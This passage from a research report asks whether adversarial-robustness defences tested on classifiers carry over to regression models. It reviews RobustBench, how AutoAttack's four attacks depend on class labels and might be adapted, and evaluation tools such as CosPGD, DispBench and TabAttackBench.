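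Strong evidence of transfer would require the ranking of defences to stay nearly the same at every bin width and in several datasets. The defences that improved the classifiers would also have to reduce the regressors' error under attack to below that of both the undefended model and a constant prediction, without an unacceptable increase in clean error. Agreement in ranking is not enough, because defences could keep the same order and all fail to help the regressor.

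Defences that reliably improved the classifiers but, even after separate tuning, did not reduce the regressors' error would be evidence against transfer. It would also be evidence against transfer if rankings of the defences agreed closely between repeated runs of the same task but not between classification and regression. If the classification and regression rankings agreed only when the angle bins were narrow, transfer would be limited to classification tasks that require nearly numerical precision.

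It also matters how much larger the regression error is when a defence is chosen from the classification results. If the best defence leaves an error of 1.1 degrees and the chosen one leaves 1.2, the classification results are still a useful guide even if the full rankings differ, but they are a poor guide if the chosen one leaves 6.

Defences are more likely to transfer to digit rotation because almost all of its adversarial error is avoidable. The experiment should therefore also use tabular data such as house prices, where changes to the inputs can alter the true value. A clear failure on one dataset would refute the claim that defences always transfer, but success on one wouldn't show that they transfer to others.

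### What existing benchmarks and attack tools offer

RobustBench ranks classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at fixed perturbation sizes. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and colleagues' RobustBench paper is 93.7% accurate on clean images and 73.7% accurate when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255. They suggest extending the benchmark to tasks including image segmentation, image retrieval, language processing and malware detection, but not to predicting a single number.

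Some of RobustBench's rules would suit a regression benchmark. Croce and colleagues treat standard and adaptive attacks as complementary and look for the lowest robust accuracy found with any of them. They also repeat the standard test themselves instead of relying on reported results.

Other rules from the classification benchmark need more care in regression. It uses perturbation sizes at which the correct label should stay the same, but a perturbation of the same size could alter an image's correct quality score. It also excludes randomised defences and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks on them are unreliable. A regression benchmark with the same rule would leave out randomised smoothing.

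#### The parts of AutoAttack that assume classes

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack's software to take a classifier's scores and the correct labels, so it can't test a plain regressor without changes. The table shows where each of its four attacks uses classes and how one could adapt that attack to regression.

| Attack | Part that assumes classes | Possible regression version |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Raises cross-entropy | Raise and lower the predicted number |
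| APGD-DLR | Compares the scores of several classes | Raise and lower the predicted number |
| FAB | Looks for the nearest boundary between two labels | Look for the nearest point where the error reaches the tolerance |
| Square Attack | Uses a loss based on class scores | Search at random for higher and lower predictions |

If a model has one output and we treat it as a class score, softmax gives that class a probability of 1 whatever the score. Cross-entropy is then always zero, and so is its gradient.

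DLR, the difference of logits ratio, has a different problem. With $z_y$ as the score of the correct label and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ as the highest and third-highest scores, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version in the standard AutoAttack also uses the fourth-highest score. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first label correct, the untargeted loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. It stays the same if we multiply all the scores by ten. Croce and Hein wanted this property because rescaling the scores doesn't change a classifier's label. The loss in a regression attack shouldn't have this property, because multiplying a predicted price or angle by ten changes the error.

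Auto-PGD chooses its step size without using classes. It starts with steps of twice the attack limit and checks progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The objective can be the prediction itself or its negative.

A regression version could also need less compute, because a single number can only go up or down, whereas the standard AutoAttack runs its DLR attack towards nine labels. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) describe the targeted version as very effective but compute-intensive. They propose an untargeted attack for classifiers that needs less compute, though it still starts from cross-entropy.

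Some regression papers, including the one on BiRQA, report results under "AutoAttack". The standard version requires class scores, so these results can be compared with others only if the paper explains which attacks it ran and which loss functions replaced the original ones.

#### Tools for images with a number at every pixel

Evaluation tools for numerical outputs are more developed in computer vision tasks that predict values at every pixel. One such task is optical flow, which estimates how each point moves between two video frames. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) reported that only two attacks existed for this task and that attack strength and robustness were not clearly defined for it. The paper proposed measures of both, along with a stronger attack.

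*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) presents a single attack for models that predict either a label or a number at every pixel. Ordinary PGD can keep increasing the loss at pixels that are already wrong and leave others almost unchanged. An earlier attack for segmentation avoids this by weighting correct and incorrect pixels differently, but it can't be extended to regression, where "there is no absolute measure of correctness". CosPGD instead weights each pixel by the cosine similarity between its prediction and target, after applying softmax to the prediction and, in regression, to the target.

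The softmax still suits classes better than numbers. If the model predicts one number per pixel, softmax turns it into 1, so every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary PGD. Optical flow has two numbers per pixel, for horizontal and vertical movement. If the model predicts (1, 1) and the target is (5, 5), softmax turns both into (0.5, 0.5). The pixel then gets the same weight as a perfect match, although both numbers are wrong by 4.

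*DispBench* (2025) provides a common test for disparity estimation, which measures how far each point shifts between two camera views to indicate the point's distance. It includes the FGSM, PGD and CosPGD attacks. Its designers wrote it from scratch because no standard tool existed. *RobustSpring* (2025) covers optical flow and related tasks, but tests image corruptions instead of attacks.

#### Tools for tables and single numbers

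*TabAttackBench* (2025) is a benchmark of attacks on tabular data. According to its review, existing benchmarks typically measure attack success, accuracy under attack and perturbation size. None of these measures gives the size of a numerical error. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, has a module for regression models as well as those for classifiers, so evaluators don't have to write everything themselves.

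An evaluator could build a regression version of AutoAttack from upward and downward Auto-PGD, a search for the tolerance boundary, and Square Attack. The evaluator would need to test it on many defended regressors, as Croce and Hein tested the original on 49 classifiers, to find out which attacks add anything. *Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, studies the contribution of each part of AutoAttack for classifiers. Its results may not hold for regressors, because three of the four attacks would use new losses and the fourth would search for a new kind of boundary.
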